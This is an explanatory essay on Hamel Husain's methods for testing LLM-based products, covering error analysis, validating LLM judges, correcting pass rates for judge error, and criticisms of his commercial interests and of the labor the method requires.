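# Hamel Husain's influence on how AI products are tested, and the criticisms of his approach

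## What does Hamel Husain tell teams to do?

Hamel Husain is a machine-learning engineer, consultant and teacher who advises companies on testing products built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text for chatbots and AI assistants. He tells teams to read the records of what their product did with its users, count the ways it went wrong, and build tests from the failures they find. He says he has worked in the field for more than twenty years, including at Airbnb and at GitHub, the code-hosting company. At GitHub he led the team that made CodeSearchNet, a 2019 project on finding code from a description in plain English, which he calls a precursor of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. He later went independent and now consults through a firm called Parlance Labs.

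Engineers call such tests "evals", a word with two common meanings. A model benchmark, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, is a shared set of tasks for comparing general-purpose models. A product eval tests whether one product, with its own prompts, tools and code, does what its makers want. Husain writes almost entirely about product evals. He and the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, who teaches a course with him, illustrate the difference in their online guide *AI Evals* (2026) with the example of an assistant that cancels orders. Its makers need to know whether it picks the right order and waits for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high benchmark score is little help there, because no benchmark has access to the company's order system.

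### Three levels of testing

In *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, Husain (2024) claimed that unsuccessful AI products "almost always share a common root cause", which was their makers' failure to build a robust way of evaluating them. This was his observation as a consultant, and he neither listed the failed products nor counted the successful ones whose makers also lacked such a system. Companies tend to call a consultant when they are stuck, which probably skews what he sees. Husain reasons that a team improves a product by judging its quality, finding the cause of faults and changing something. He finds that many teams only make changes, so they cannot know whether a change helped.

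Husain's example was Lucy, an assistant that the software company Rechat built for real-estate agents. The team improved Lucy quickly at first by rewriting the prompt (the instructions that the model receives with each request), but then progress stalled. Fixing one problem caused another, the prompt grew longer with special cases, and the team had little evidence of how well Lucy worked beyond vibe checks, which are informal trials with no recorded results. Husain and Rechat responded with three levels of testing.

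Level 1 consists of code-based evals, which are automatic checks that apply a fixed rule. When an agent asks Lucy for homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for under $2 million, the model turns the request into a database query, and a line of code checks how many listings came back. The team wrote requests that should match exactly one listing, several listings, or none. A second check searches Lucy's replies for UUIDs, long strings that identify database records and that no customer should see. The prompt includes an instruction to leave these out, but the check is there for when the model fails to follow it. For the contacts feature, Rechat had a language model write pairs of instructions, one to create a contact and one to look up the same contact, and the test fails unless the database returns exactly one record. Rechat ended up with hundreds of these checks. Husain runs them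 on every code change and does not insist on a perfect score, since how many failures to tolerate is a product decision.

At Level 2, people read traces and mark each one good or bad. A trace is the full record of one interaction with the product, including the messages, the documents it retrieved and its calls to other software. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to pass or fail another model's output on a stated criterion, can then apply their verdicts to more traces than anyone has time to read. Level 3 is A/B testing, in which different users get different versions of the product and the company compares what they do. Each level costs more than the one before, so Husain runs Level 2 on a regular schedule and keeps Level 3 for major changes to fairly mature products.

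### Reading before testing

In 2024 Husain put code-based checks first and told readers to look at their traces if they had trouble thinking of any, although he was already urging them to read many traces. By autumn 2026 he and Shankar put reading traces first. They advise against writing evals before building a feature, because an LLM can fail in too many ways for anyone to guess which ones will matter. They make an exception for constraints the team can state in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. Otherwise, teams should start with error analysis, in which they read traces, note what went wrong, group the notes and count each group.

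The procedure in *AI Evals* starts with a pool of about 100 varied traces. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) can help choose traces that cover different users and tasks. A team without users can have an LLM write requests once the team has decided how they should vary. For a recipe app, they might vary by diet, cuisine and complexity. The team then runs the requests through the real product and reads the output.

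Someone then reads at least 30 of the traces by hand and writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong from the user's side. Husain and Shankar call this open coding, a term from qualitative social research. They suggest noting the first thing that goes wrong in a trace, since later errors often follow from it, and waiting until later to look for causes. The notes include problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, if a support assistant tells a customer that a parcel has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader notes the missing link even if the assistant had no way to fetch one. The reader does the first 30 by hand because seeing an agent's guesses too early can bias them toward looking for the same problems.

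The next step is axial coding, in which the reader groups the notes into failure modes (specific, recurring ways the product goes wrong) and counts the traces in each. An LLM may propose the groups, but a person has to check them. In Husain and Shankar's example, an LLM groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although the two need different fixes. Once the reader has the first groups, an agent searches the remaining traces for similar cases, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing until further traces reveal no new failure modes and don't change existing ones.

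A random sample of 100 traces will almost certainly include a failure that occurs in 5% of conversations, but it has about a 37% chance of missing one that occurs in 1%. Choosing varied traces instead of random ones makes rare failures more likely to appear, but the counts no longer reliably estimate how often users run into each failure. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch and running targeted searches for rare failures. The counts are best used as a rough order of priority, and they are probably good enough for that because the largest groups of failures tend to be much larger than the rest.

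*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides the best research support for reading outputs first. It describes a study in which nine industry practitioners used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. EvalGen proposes criteria for judging a model's outputs and generates candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user grades sample outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with the grades. Users could also start grading before they set their criteria, but even those who did kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out their criteria by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift.

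The EvalGen study was small, with nine people working on one adapted task, and it had no comparison group that wrote a full rubric (a list of grading criteria) and stuck to it. It supports the view that a rubric written in advance will need revision. Husain and Shankar go further and argue that a detailed early rubric does harm, because reviewers busy ticking items overlook problems not on the list. In their example, a support assistant hands every refund to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer checking compliance would pass it, but someone reading the conversations might notice that customers find the process maddening. The argument is plausible, but it rests on their teaching and consulting, and the EvalGen study did not test it.

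### One expert and two grades

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar want one person, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to decide what counts as a failure. It should be someone who knows the subject and the users, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that reads contracts. This gives the team one standard and avoids long arguments over labels. Larger organizations, or those that serve several cultures, may need more than one reviewer. The reviewers then label the same traces independently, measure how much they agree beyond chance, and rewrite the rubric where they differ.

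Relying on one expert risks making that person's blind spots the definition of quality. A sole expert can also be inconsistent. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024), Husain describes building an LLM judge for Honeycomb, a software company whose Query Assistant turns plain-English questions into database queries. Phillip Carter, the expert there, read the judge's written explanations and realized that he had been grading some edge cases inconsistently. Husain rightly sees this as a benefit of the process, but it also means that a trusted expert's first round of labels is worth rechecking. Checks that don't depend on the expert's judgment, such as user feedback and A/B tests, matter more with one expert than with a panel.

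The expert marks each trace as a pass or a fail and writes a critique. Husain has argued against 1-to-5 scores since 2024, because reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and produce averages, such as 3.7, that teams don't know how to act on. Companies that use a scale also end up setting a cutoff for "good enough" anyway. He and Shankar add that detecting a difference on a five-point scale takes a larger sample. That seems to me the weakest of their reasons when stated so generally, because consistent raters would convey more information with a five-point score than with a pass or fail.

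The argument against rating scales depends on raters being inconsistent, which they often are. To track gradual progress, Husain and Shankar suggest that teams split quality into parts and check each one. For example, a team would record that a reply contains four of five expected facts instead of giving it a 4 for accuracy.

Pass/fail grading can hide serious flaws from a team that tracks only the pass rate. In one of Husain's sample gradings, a user asks to cancel a flight, and the assistant cancels it without asking for confirmation. Husain grades this a pass because the user got what he asked for, but in the critique he calls the missing confirmation a critical oversight.

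Husain's preference for specific failures also makes him distrust ready-made metrics. Many evaluation tools come with scores for "helpfulness", "coherence" or "hallucination" (making things up). *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) calls such metrics "worse than useless" and describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in helpfulness while their users still struggled with basic tasks. Husain reports that these scores tend not to track experts' verdicts in the data he has analyzed, though he has not published that comparison in his guides. In 2026 he took the milder position that a generic score can help a team find odd traces to read, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of quality.

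### The leasing assistant

Husain's most common teaching example is NurtureBoss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment-rental business. In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, he says he worked with the company and has its permission to use anonymized data. According to the *Field Guide*, the founder, Jacob, and his team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation beside a box for notes. They and Husain collected the notes in a spreadsheet, had an LLM draft a list of failure modes, sorted the conversations by failure mode, and counted them with a pivot table. Three groups made up more than 60% of all problems: awkward or forgetful conversation, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling.

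Dates were the assistant's worst problem. It got requests like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now" wrong 66% of the time. Husain writes in his newsletter *New Blog Post* that it also suggested random dates, some in past years. The team sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for each type and worked until the results improved. Husain says the success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

The rise from 33% to 95% is for date handling alone, not the product as a whole. The post omits how many conversations each percentage is based on, whether the 95% comes from fresh conversations or from the tests the team had been working against, and what the team changed to fix the dates. Even so, a 62-point gain is too large to be noise in any reasonable sample. The case shows that the method is good at finding specific faults. A few dozen conversations made it plain that the product misread relative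 dates, whereas a general helpfulness score would have been a poor guide to the problem.

### Checking the judge

Code can check a date, but deciding whether an assistant should have handed a caller to a human often takes judgment. Husain allows an LLM judge for such decisions if the team tests the judge first, and he wants each judge to look for one failure. In September 2026, he tried an eval tool from the AI company Anthropic on leasing conversations and complained that it had combined four checks on call transfers into one evaluator, when plain code could have handled three of them.

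To test a judge, the expert labels 100 to 200 traces for the failure in question. The team uses 10% to 20% of them as worked examples in the judge's prompt, and 40% to 45% to compare the judge with the expert while revising the prompt. It sets the rest aside for one final measurement, because the revised prompt may work well only on the traces the team has already seen. Because of criteria drift, the expert may also have to relabel old traces when the standard changes, so that the judge isn't fitted to the old standard.

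The judge's rate of agreement with the expert can be misleading when failures are rare. If 10% of outputs fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but catches no failures. At Honeycomb, Husain's judge reached more than 90% agreement with Carter after three rounds, and this was informative because about half of the examples were failures. In most products failures are rarer. In his talk *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026), Husain complained that he sees teams report accuracy everywhere, even though it hides a failure that occurs 5% of the time.

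Two separate rates solve the problem. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of human-labeled passes that the judge also passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of human-labeled failures that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero. (In *AI Evals* Husain and Shankar use "positive" for the presence of an error, which swaps the two names.)

Husain and Shankar also teach teams how to use the same two rates to correct the judge's score on new, unlabeled traces. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) lists "bias correction" as a step in *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for coding agents. The instructions include the formula as an optional step, and *judgy*, a small program library from their course, also contains it. The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and epidemiologists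 use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the short derivation. The outputs that a judge passes are of two kinds, good ones that it passes correctly and bad ones that it lets through:

observed pass rate = TPR × true pass rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

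true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.85 passes 80% of new traces, the corrected pass rate is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1), or 0.65 / 0.80, which is 0.8125. At that rate, 8,125 of 10,000 traces are good. The judge passes about 7,719 of those and about 281 of the 1,875 bad ones, for a total of 8,000, which matches the 80% observed.

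The correction here is just over one point, but it is sensitive to the rates used to calculate it. If the TPR were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same observed 80% would mean a true rate of about 87%. In a final test set with 20 human-labeled passes, which is about what *Validate Evaluator* recommends, a single trace changes the TPR by five points. The instructions therefore call for a confidence interval around the corrected figure and warn that the true rate behind a reported 85% could easily be anywhere from 78% to 92%.

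The formula also becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. Its denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is zero for a judge that does no better than chance, and a small denominator magnifies measurement errors. Husain and Shankar's target of more than 90% on both rates keeps the denominator above 0.8, and their minimum of 80% keeps it above 0.6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines judges below that level, and the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge's denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's rates for both could produce a confident verdict for the worse model. Fiedler compared general-purpose models, but the same algebra applies to a company deciding whether to replace the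 model in its product, so the company needs human labels on outputs from both models before it compares their pass rates.

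## How did his ideas spread, and does selling them weaken his case?

Husain developed his advice as a paid consultant and spread it mostly through free articles about that work. According to a biography from AI Engineer, which runs conferences for people who build AI products, he was vice president of applied analytics at the consulting firm AlixPartners from 2011 to 2015. He then worked at the machine-learning company DataRobot before joining Airbnb and GitHub.

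Husain turned to evals after writing about other topics. The posts listed on his blog for late 2023 cover how to run language models faster and how to choose data for training them. He published *Your AI Product Needs Evals* on March 29, 2024, two days after a post on whether fine-tuning (training an existing model further on one's own examples) was still worthwhile. By 2026 evals had become his main subject, and seven of the nine posts he lists for that year are about them.

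Simon Willison, an influential programmer who created the data tool Datasette and blogs about language models, recommended the 2024 post soon after it appeared. On March 31, he called it "exactly the tutorial I was needing". Willison said he already knew he had to get beyond vibe checks but had lacked a thorough guide to building tests. He singled out the worked example and the technique of having a model write test requests. For readers like him, who already knew that testing mattered, Husain's main contribution was probably a procedure.

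Two months later Husain reached a larger audience with "What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs", which he wrote with Eugene Yan, Bryan Bischof, Charles Frye, Jason Liu and Shankar. O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, ran it in three parts between May 28 and June 6, 2024. In early 2025 O'Reilly also published a podcast interview with Husain, an article for executives that he wrote with Greg Ceccarelli, and his *Field Guide*, which had appeared on his blog three weeks earlier.

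### The course, the book and OpenAI

Husain and Shankar began teaching their paid course, *AI Evals For Engineers & PMs* ("PMs" are product managers), in 2025, and in November 2026 they counted over 5,000 students. Students get live lectures, office hours, six optional homework assignments and a course reader of more than 200 pages, and they can retake the course with any later cohort for free. In addition to finding and counting failures, the syllabus now covers attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

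In September 2025 the two teachers were guests on Lenny's Podcast, Lenny Rachitsky's popular interview show about building technology products. Many of his listeners manage products and don't write code, and error analysis suits them because it takes no programming. The course page recommends a one-hour conversation with Rachitsky as an introduction to the subject.

In May 2026, *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026) was an early release with five of its ten chapters available, including the one on error analysis. By late October, O'Reilly was offering a 240-page version on its subscription platform, and the bookseller Agenda Bookshop had listed the paperback for October 31.

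An author biography that was online in May described Husain as "currently an independent consultant". In late November the course page listed him as working on "Applied Evals @ OpenAI", without a start date. OpenAI has a team of that name, and its job advertisement, reposted by The Rundown AI, says the team turns customers' complex work into measurements that guide both product quality and model training. Husain's earlier work was almost all on products that other companies had built on top of a finished model, so a job like this could let his ideas influence the models themselves more directly.

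### How good is the evidence of influence?

The most direct evidence comes from Harrison Chase, the chief executive of LangChain, which makes tools for building LLM products. In an endorsement on the course page, Chase says LangChain made many improvements to LangSmith, its tool for recording traces and running evals, because of Husain's work. Chase was in a position to know, and LangSmith's users would get those improvements even if they had never heard of Husain. But Chase does not say what the improvements were, and Husain and Shankar chose his endorsement to help sell their course.

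More recently, Husain criticized Anthropic's eval tool in *Claude's new auto eval tool* (2026), and the tool's author told him that he appreciated the feedback and would update the tool in response. This shows that a developer at a leading AI company took his objections seriously, though the account is Husain's own and the developer had only promised a change. Husain also noted that Anthropic's announcement of the tool stressed looking at data and sampling it intelligently, as he does. Anthropic's engineers may have learned that from him or from the data-science tradition he draws on.

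The other endorsements on the course page are weaker than they look. Of the six named endorsers, three are Yan, Bischof and Frye, who wrote the 2024 O'Reilly article with Husain. A fourth is George Siemens, the chief executive of Matter & Space, who had sought Husain's help with testing his company's products. These four know his work firsthand, but they are colleagues and a customer. Willison's praise carries more weight because he first gave it in 2024, before there was a course to promote. He repeated it in 2025, when he pointed readers to the free answers Husain had collected from the course and called robust evals the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and ones whose makers simply hope they work.

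The number of students grew from over 2,000 in an undated advertisement to over 3,000 in the May 2026 biography and over 5,000 by that autumn, from more than 500 companies. People do not usually spend weeks on a subject they consider useless, and the growth suggests that former students were not warning others away. Enrollment shows that his ideas reached people, but not that they began reading traces at work or that their products improved. The mailing list, which had more than 25,000 readers according to the May biography, and the podcast audiences are also evidence only of reach.

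Husain's effect is also hard to separate from the growth of the industry. Many companies released their first LLM products between 2023 and 2026, found that the products failed in strange ways, and needed a way to test them, so interest in evals would have risen without him. He is more likely to have influenced how teams do evals, especially the habit of reading traces before choosing metrics.

### Old methods under new names

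Husain did not invent the main parts of his method. OpenAI released a testing framework called Evals in March 2023, a year before his first post on the subject. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, had for years told students to review a system's mistakes by hand and count them by type. Open and axial coding come from grounded theory, a way of building explanations from interviews and field notes. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory in the 1960s, and Strauss later developed it with Juliet Corbin.

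Husain says much the same in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, a talk he gave at the PyAI conference and published in March 2026. "None of this is new," he writes. "The names changed, the work did not." He matches each part of evals to an established part of data science. Reading traces is exploratory data analysis, in which an analyst looks through raw data before settling on a question. Checking an LLM judge against human labels is model evaluation, and building a realistic test set is experimental design.

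Husain wanted to encourage data scientists who feared they had lost their place. Companies used to need them to train a model before shipping any product that used AI. Now an engineer can rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and build a product without them. Husain replies that most of their job was always checking whether a system works on data it has not seen, tracking down faults in systems that behave unpredictably, and choosing good measures. He argues that all of this work remains when the model is rented.

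He extends the argument to coding agents. OpenAI had described a software project on which its agents worked alone for months inside a "harness", the tests and specifications that keep an agent on course. Husain points out that the harness also gave the agents logs, metrics and traces so they could tell when they were going wrong. Someone has to decide what those metrics should measure, and he regards that as data science too.

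The talk is persuasive about where the methods come from but less so about who uses them well. For each of five common mistakes, Husain contrasts what careless teams do with what "a data scientist" would do, which compares one profession's best habits with another's worst. Plenty of data scientists have reported accuracy on lopsided data or trusted labels they never checked, and Husain doesn't compare products built with and without data scientists. A fairer claim would be that the good habits are old and well tested, and that people in any profession can neglect them.

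Statisticians and machine-learning researchers with no stake in Husain's course established long ago that a system should be tested on examples its makers did not use to tune it. A skeptic can therefore ignore everything Husain has said and still have good reason to test an LLM judge on held-out human labels. The older work gives much less support to his and Shankar's own choices, such as putting one expert in charge, reviewing about 100 traces, and reading traces before writing almost any tests. The evidence for those choices is mostly their own experience.

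### The commercial criticism

Husain has made a living from the problem he describes. He wrote in 2024 that unsuccessful AI products nearly always lacked a robust evaluation system, and he sold consulting to companies that wanted one. He now sells a course on building one, listed at $4,500 in November 2026. His posts advertise the course as well as give advice. Both the Anthropic review and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026), which he wrote with Antaripa Saha, appeared under a banner offering 25% off the course. In the review, he concludes that he would hold off on Anthropic's tool for now and is happy with the instructions for coding agents that he and Shankar wrote.

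His evidence has the same problem. The success stories in his guides come mainly from companies he worked with, and he chooses which ones to tell. When a client's product doesn't improve, neither he nor the client has much reason to publish the details. The stories are also few. His best-known guides rely heavily on Rechat, Honeycomb and NurtureBoss, and both the Anthropic review and the post with Saha again use conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant.

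A handful of successes from a long list of clients proves little, as a rough calculation shows. According to the biography, Husain has helped to build or evaluate more than 35 AI products. Suppose, for illustration, that one product in ten would have improved dramatically anyway, because a better model came out or someone fixed an obvious bug. One would then expect three or four of 35 products to improve dramatically even if his method did nothing, and the chance of at least one doing so would be about 97%. A consultant could report all of these improvements truthfully and sincerely believe he had caused them.

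This conflict-of-interest argument doesn't assume that Husain is acting in bad faith. It would apply to anyone who sold training in a method and was also the main source of evidence for it. It also doesn't depend on how much he earns. Multiplying the $4,500 list price by 5,000 students wouldn't show that anyway, because there are 25% discount offers and teams of two or more get at least 20% off.

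### How much should it count against him?

Husain publishes the core of his method for free, so a team can follow it without paying him. The online guide *AI Evals* explains the method, the instructions for coding agents are open source, and *Ship AI Products with Confidence* is a free series of 17 emails with two free e-books. The free material also brings him customers, since the email series introduces new subscribers to ideas from the full course. Whatever his motive, a doubtful reader can try the method on 100 traces and see whether it turns up anything, which they couldn't do if he shared it only with clients.

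He also advises teams to be selective about what they measure, although a seller of evals might be tempted to tell them to measure everything. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, he says there are infinitely many things to measure and that a team should look for the most valuable one to start with. The course teaches students to rank failures and to recognize when a metric is only noise.

His defenders could also point to his attacks on ready-made metrics, which many companies sell. I find this less convincing as evidence that money doesn't shape his views, because he teaches teams to build their own metrics and so gains financially when they give up on ready-made ones. He hasn't avoided vendors either. He and Jim Blomo hosted a free session, *How OpenAI Customers Use Evals To Build Better AI Products*, that promised a preview of OpenAI's own eval products. His praise for a rival approach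 is better evidence of his independence. In the Anthropic review, he wrote that the tool was better at finding problems in a single pass than any other he had seen, which didn't help him sell a course on finding them by hand.

Husain's financial interest is a reason to give his word less weight, because he might make the same claims even if they were false. It doesn't affect evidence that doesn't depend on his word. It therefore makes sense to rely less on his general claims about why products fail and more on what others can check.

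By that standard, some of his cases are weaker than others. A bare report that a client's product improved would be worth little, for the reasons above. The NurtureBoss story is more useful because it shows how the team came to work on dates. A better model might have fixed the dates by itself, but the team would not have learned from it that dates were the problem. The study of EvalGen also deserves more trust than the sales material, even though its first author, Shankar, now teaches the course. It appeared in 2024, before the course existed, and describes its method in enough detail for others to criticize it.

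Husain's listing at OpenAI adds a different kind of commercial interest. OpenAI sells models and eval products, and it competes with Anthropic and Google. That matters for any comparison of AI companies' products he makes as an employee, but much less for his advice to read one's own traces, which a team can follow with any company's model.

People who don't sell evals could best answer the criticism by running a trial. They could recruit similar teams, have half begin with error analysis and half with ready-made metrics, and give every team the same number of hours. Outside reviewers would then grade fresh conversations from each product without knowing which group had built it. Husain and Shankar could help by inviting students to take part before their course begins. The result would count heavily against his central recommendation if the teams that started with error analysis did no better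 than the others. If they did much better, his financial interest in the method would hardly matter.

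## Does the method take too much labor, and does every product need it?

Critics who say the method takes too much work can cite Husain and Shankar themselves, who write in *AI Evals* that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time in the projects they had worked on. The figure dates from July 2025 or earlier, since Willison quoted it that month in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025). Few small teams would plan to devote that much time to it. The Substack essay *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* says "Nobody wants to label data." It complains that labeling is laborious and takes specialized knowledge, and that the people who have that knowledge would rather build things.

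Husain and Shankar reply that evaluation is part of development, like debugging. Many of the problems in traces are ordinary bugs, which the team fixes on the spot without building a test. This answers part of the complaint, because a team that never reads its traces still has to fix those bugs, but only after customers have run into them. But Husain and Shankar don't separate the time spent fixing bugs from the time spent reading and labeling, so the figure doesn't show how much work their method adds. The figure also comes from consultants hired to work on evaluation, so it is probably higher than most teams would see.

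### Counting the hours

A made-up example gives a rough idea of the labor involved. If a trace takes three minutes to read, 100 traces take five hours. Suppose the team then finds five failure modes that need an LLM judge, and its expert labels 150 traces for each at one minute per label. That takes another 12.5 hours, for a total of 17.5. Sixty percent of one engineer's 160-hour month is 96 hours, and reading and labeling would take less than a fifth of that time. The rest would have to go to other work, such as tracing failures to their causes, fixing them and building the tests.

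Most of the 17.5 hours goes to the judges. If code could check three of the five failure modes, the total would drop to ten hours. Husain and Shankar recommend judges only for failures that persist after the team has fixed its prompt, partly because a judge needs weekly maintenance. They would also run a test less often, or drop it, once the product always passes it.

Estimating one minute per label understates the work when failures are rare. Husain and Shankar recommend at least 50 failing examples for debugging a judge. If 2% of conversations fail, an expert reading at random would need about 2,500 traces to find 50 failures, which is nearly 42 hours of work for a single judge. Good sampling can save far more time than faster reading. If a search for signs of failure, such as repeated retries, produced a batch in which a quarter of the traces failed, the expert would need to read only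 about 200.

The work also continues after launch. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 in each week between. At three minutes per trace, this takes 6.5 to 12 hours every four weeks. A mature product may need only a monthly review.

New features add less work than one might expect, because different requests often fail for the same reason. A product that misreads dates will get them wrong whether the user is booking a tour or asking for a report. Supporting another language adds more work. Husain and Shankar warn against relying on machine translation, because it can lose tone and cultural meaning. They want a reviewer who knows both the language and the users' culture. Reading 100 traces in each of four languages would take 20 hours and might require four people.

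Reviewing AI agents that work for a long time can take even longer. At 20 minutes per trace, 100 traces take 33 hours. Husain and Shankar save time by looking for the first failure, hiding technical details until the reader needs them, and building tools that pull out the relevant evidence, such as the contract clauses that bear on an answer. They also use a table to count where agents fail, matching the last step that worked with the first that didn't. In one of their examples, 12 runs failed between writing a database query and running it, and only two between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry, so the team would know to start with the queries.

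Some outputs take a lot of work to check, even when a team samples them well. In June 2026 Husain described a workers' compensation tool that read a patient's records and wrote an expert report, often of fifty pages or more. To trust the report, the doctor had to go back through the records, which could take as long as writing it. Husain advised the founder to have the tool extract facts, link each one to its page in the records and point out contradictions. The doctor would settle these first, and the tool would then assemble the report from what the doctor had checked. Testing would also take less work, because each fact or contradiction is a small thing to grade.

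This is some of Husain's best advice on reducing labor, because the same change saves time for both testers and users. It works less well when the quality of the whole matters more than the accuracy of its parts. A medical report can get every fact right and still reach the wrong conclusion, and judging the conclusion takes an expert who has considered all the evidence.

For a team that can't do any of this, Husain and Shankar's minimum is for one expert to spend 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. This allows 36 to 90 seconds per output, which is enough to read a short chat but not a long agent run. If a failure occurs 5% of the time, the chance of missing it is about 36% with a random sample of 20 and about 8% with a sample of 50. The expert will usually notice if a change has broken something common, and a company with paying customers should be able to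 spare the half hour.

### Why coding agents seemed to do without evals

In 2025 some builders questioned whether successful products needed evals at all. They pointed to coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, whose makers had relied on vibe checks and on using the product themselves. Shankar responded with an essay, *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, which Husain supported. She argued that the companies that make the models test them heavily on programming, so they have already done much of the testing that a coding agent needs. Those companies are unlikely to have tested whether a model follows one landlord's rules for rescheduling a tour.

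Shankar's argument explains why Claude Code is a poor guide for most companies, but it also partly supports the skeptics, because if a product can inherit testing, the amount its own makers need to do depends on the product. Coding agents have other advantages. Their builders are programmers who use them all day, so they notice many failures without a formal review. Husain calls coding one of the most verifiable kinds of work, since programmers can run tests and see which lines changed. The makers of a leasing assistant don't usually use it to find an apartment, so they are less likely to notice its failures themselves, and a renter who gets a wrong date may go elsewhere without telling anyone.

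The two sides also used the word "evals" differently. *AI Evals* defines evaluation as "the systematic measurement of quality", and on Lenny's Podcast (2025) the pair described evals as data analytics on an LLM application. Under definitions this broad, engineers who use their own product every day, record its faults and count them are doing evals. The claim that every product needs evals would then be close to true by definition, because almost no successful company would be a counterexample.

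Some skeptics recommend similar work under other names. *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* recommends a quality assurance department that measures how well the product works, which Husain and Shankar would call evals. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* tries to explain AI product quality without using the word "evals". It recommends estimating quality before launch, collecting signals of quality from real customers, and having a way to find and fix problems, all of which Husain's method covers.

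Whether a team should write down and count failures or trust its impressions depends on how quickly the builders would notice a failure by themselves and how much harm it would do before then. A company whose chatbot gives medical advice needs to record and count failures, while a few programmers building a tool for their own use can rely on impressions for a long time. The broad definition doesn't settle which approach a team should take, or show that every team needs labeled test sets and LLM judges.

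In 2026 Anthropic published an account of regressions (changes that make a product worse) in Claude Code and acknowledged that its evals had missed them. A skeptic can fairly argue that if one of the world's best-funded AI companies can't catch such problems with evals, a small company shouldn't expect much from them. Anthropic's staff also use Claude Code, and that didn't keep the regressions from reaching customers either, so the case counts against relying on either evals or staff use alone. It also supports Husain's advice to keep reading new traces after the tests are in place, because a test suite covers only the failures that someone thought to include.

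An August 2026 post on Steve's Blog suggests a way to check whether a test suite can catch regressions. The team puts a failure it has already fixed back into a private copy of the product and runs the tests. If the score doesn't move, the suite can't detect even a problem the team knows about. The post argues that a suite measuring the wrong thing is worse than none, because it gives the team unearned confidence. A suite that passes this check may still miss new kinds of failure, but the check takes little time and would expose a useless suite.

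Companies with many users can also catch regressions with A/B tests. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests lead it to ship a better-performing change. The company learns something from about 64% of them, such as by catching a regression or ruling out an idea. Spotify now uses LLM judges alongside these experiments to raise the share that succeed. If Spotify finds it worthwhile to screen changes before A/B testing them, a company with too few users for A/B tests has more reason to screen them.

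### Ng's case for rough tests

Andrew Ng agrees with the critics that evals can seem like too much work, but he attributes this to the belief that they have to be thorough. In the letter *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025), he describes teams that have people read dozens of outputs after every update, because building automated tests looks like a big project and reading the outputs again seems quicker on any given day. Ng thinks these teams automate too late. He advises them to start with a quick, partial, noisy test, perhaps with only five examples, and improve it over time.

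Ng's concern is almost the opposite of Husain's complaint that teams automate too early, mostly because they have different teams in mind. Ng is writing for people who already read their outputs and are stuck doing it by hand, whereas Husain often meets people who have bought a dashboard but don't read any outputs. Ng doesn't object to reading outputs either. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, he uses error analysis to find agents that perform each step well but still produce a worse overall result than a person would. He takes this as a sign that the fixed sequence of steps may be too rigid.

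Five examples are enough to catch a feature that has stopped working, but not much else. A product that fails 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five. So Ng's approach suits the early weeks of a project, when failures are common and the product changes daily. It becomes risky if the team never adds more examples and treats a perfect score as evidence of quality.

Automated tests also take money and time to run. An earlier letter by Ng, *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, gives the example of developers who want to know whether a fact-checking agent would improve a research system that already has one agent to gather material and another to write. Each time they test such an idea, they have to pay for the model calls and wait for the results, which slows the experimenting that the tests were meant to speed up. A small test set reduces both the expense and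 the wait.

### Can AI do the reading?

The labor objection would be much weaker if an AI system could read the traces itself. Husain used to firmly oppose delegating this reading. Behind the Craft, a newsletter that published ten lessons from an interview with him, described his first step as labeling more than 100 conversations by hand. In Lenny's Newsletter, he allowed an LLM to make a first attempt at grouping the notes but called too much automation "a common trap". As late as March 2026, he told an audience that LLMs "cannot look at the data for you", because people don't know what they want until they have seen the outputs.

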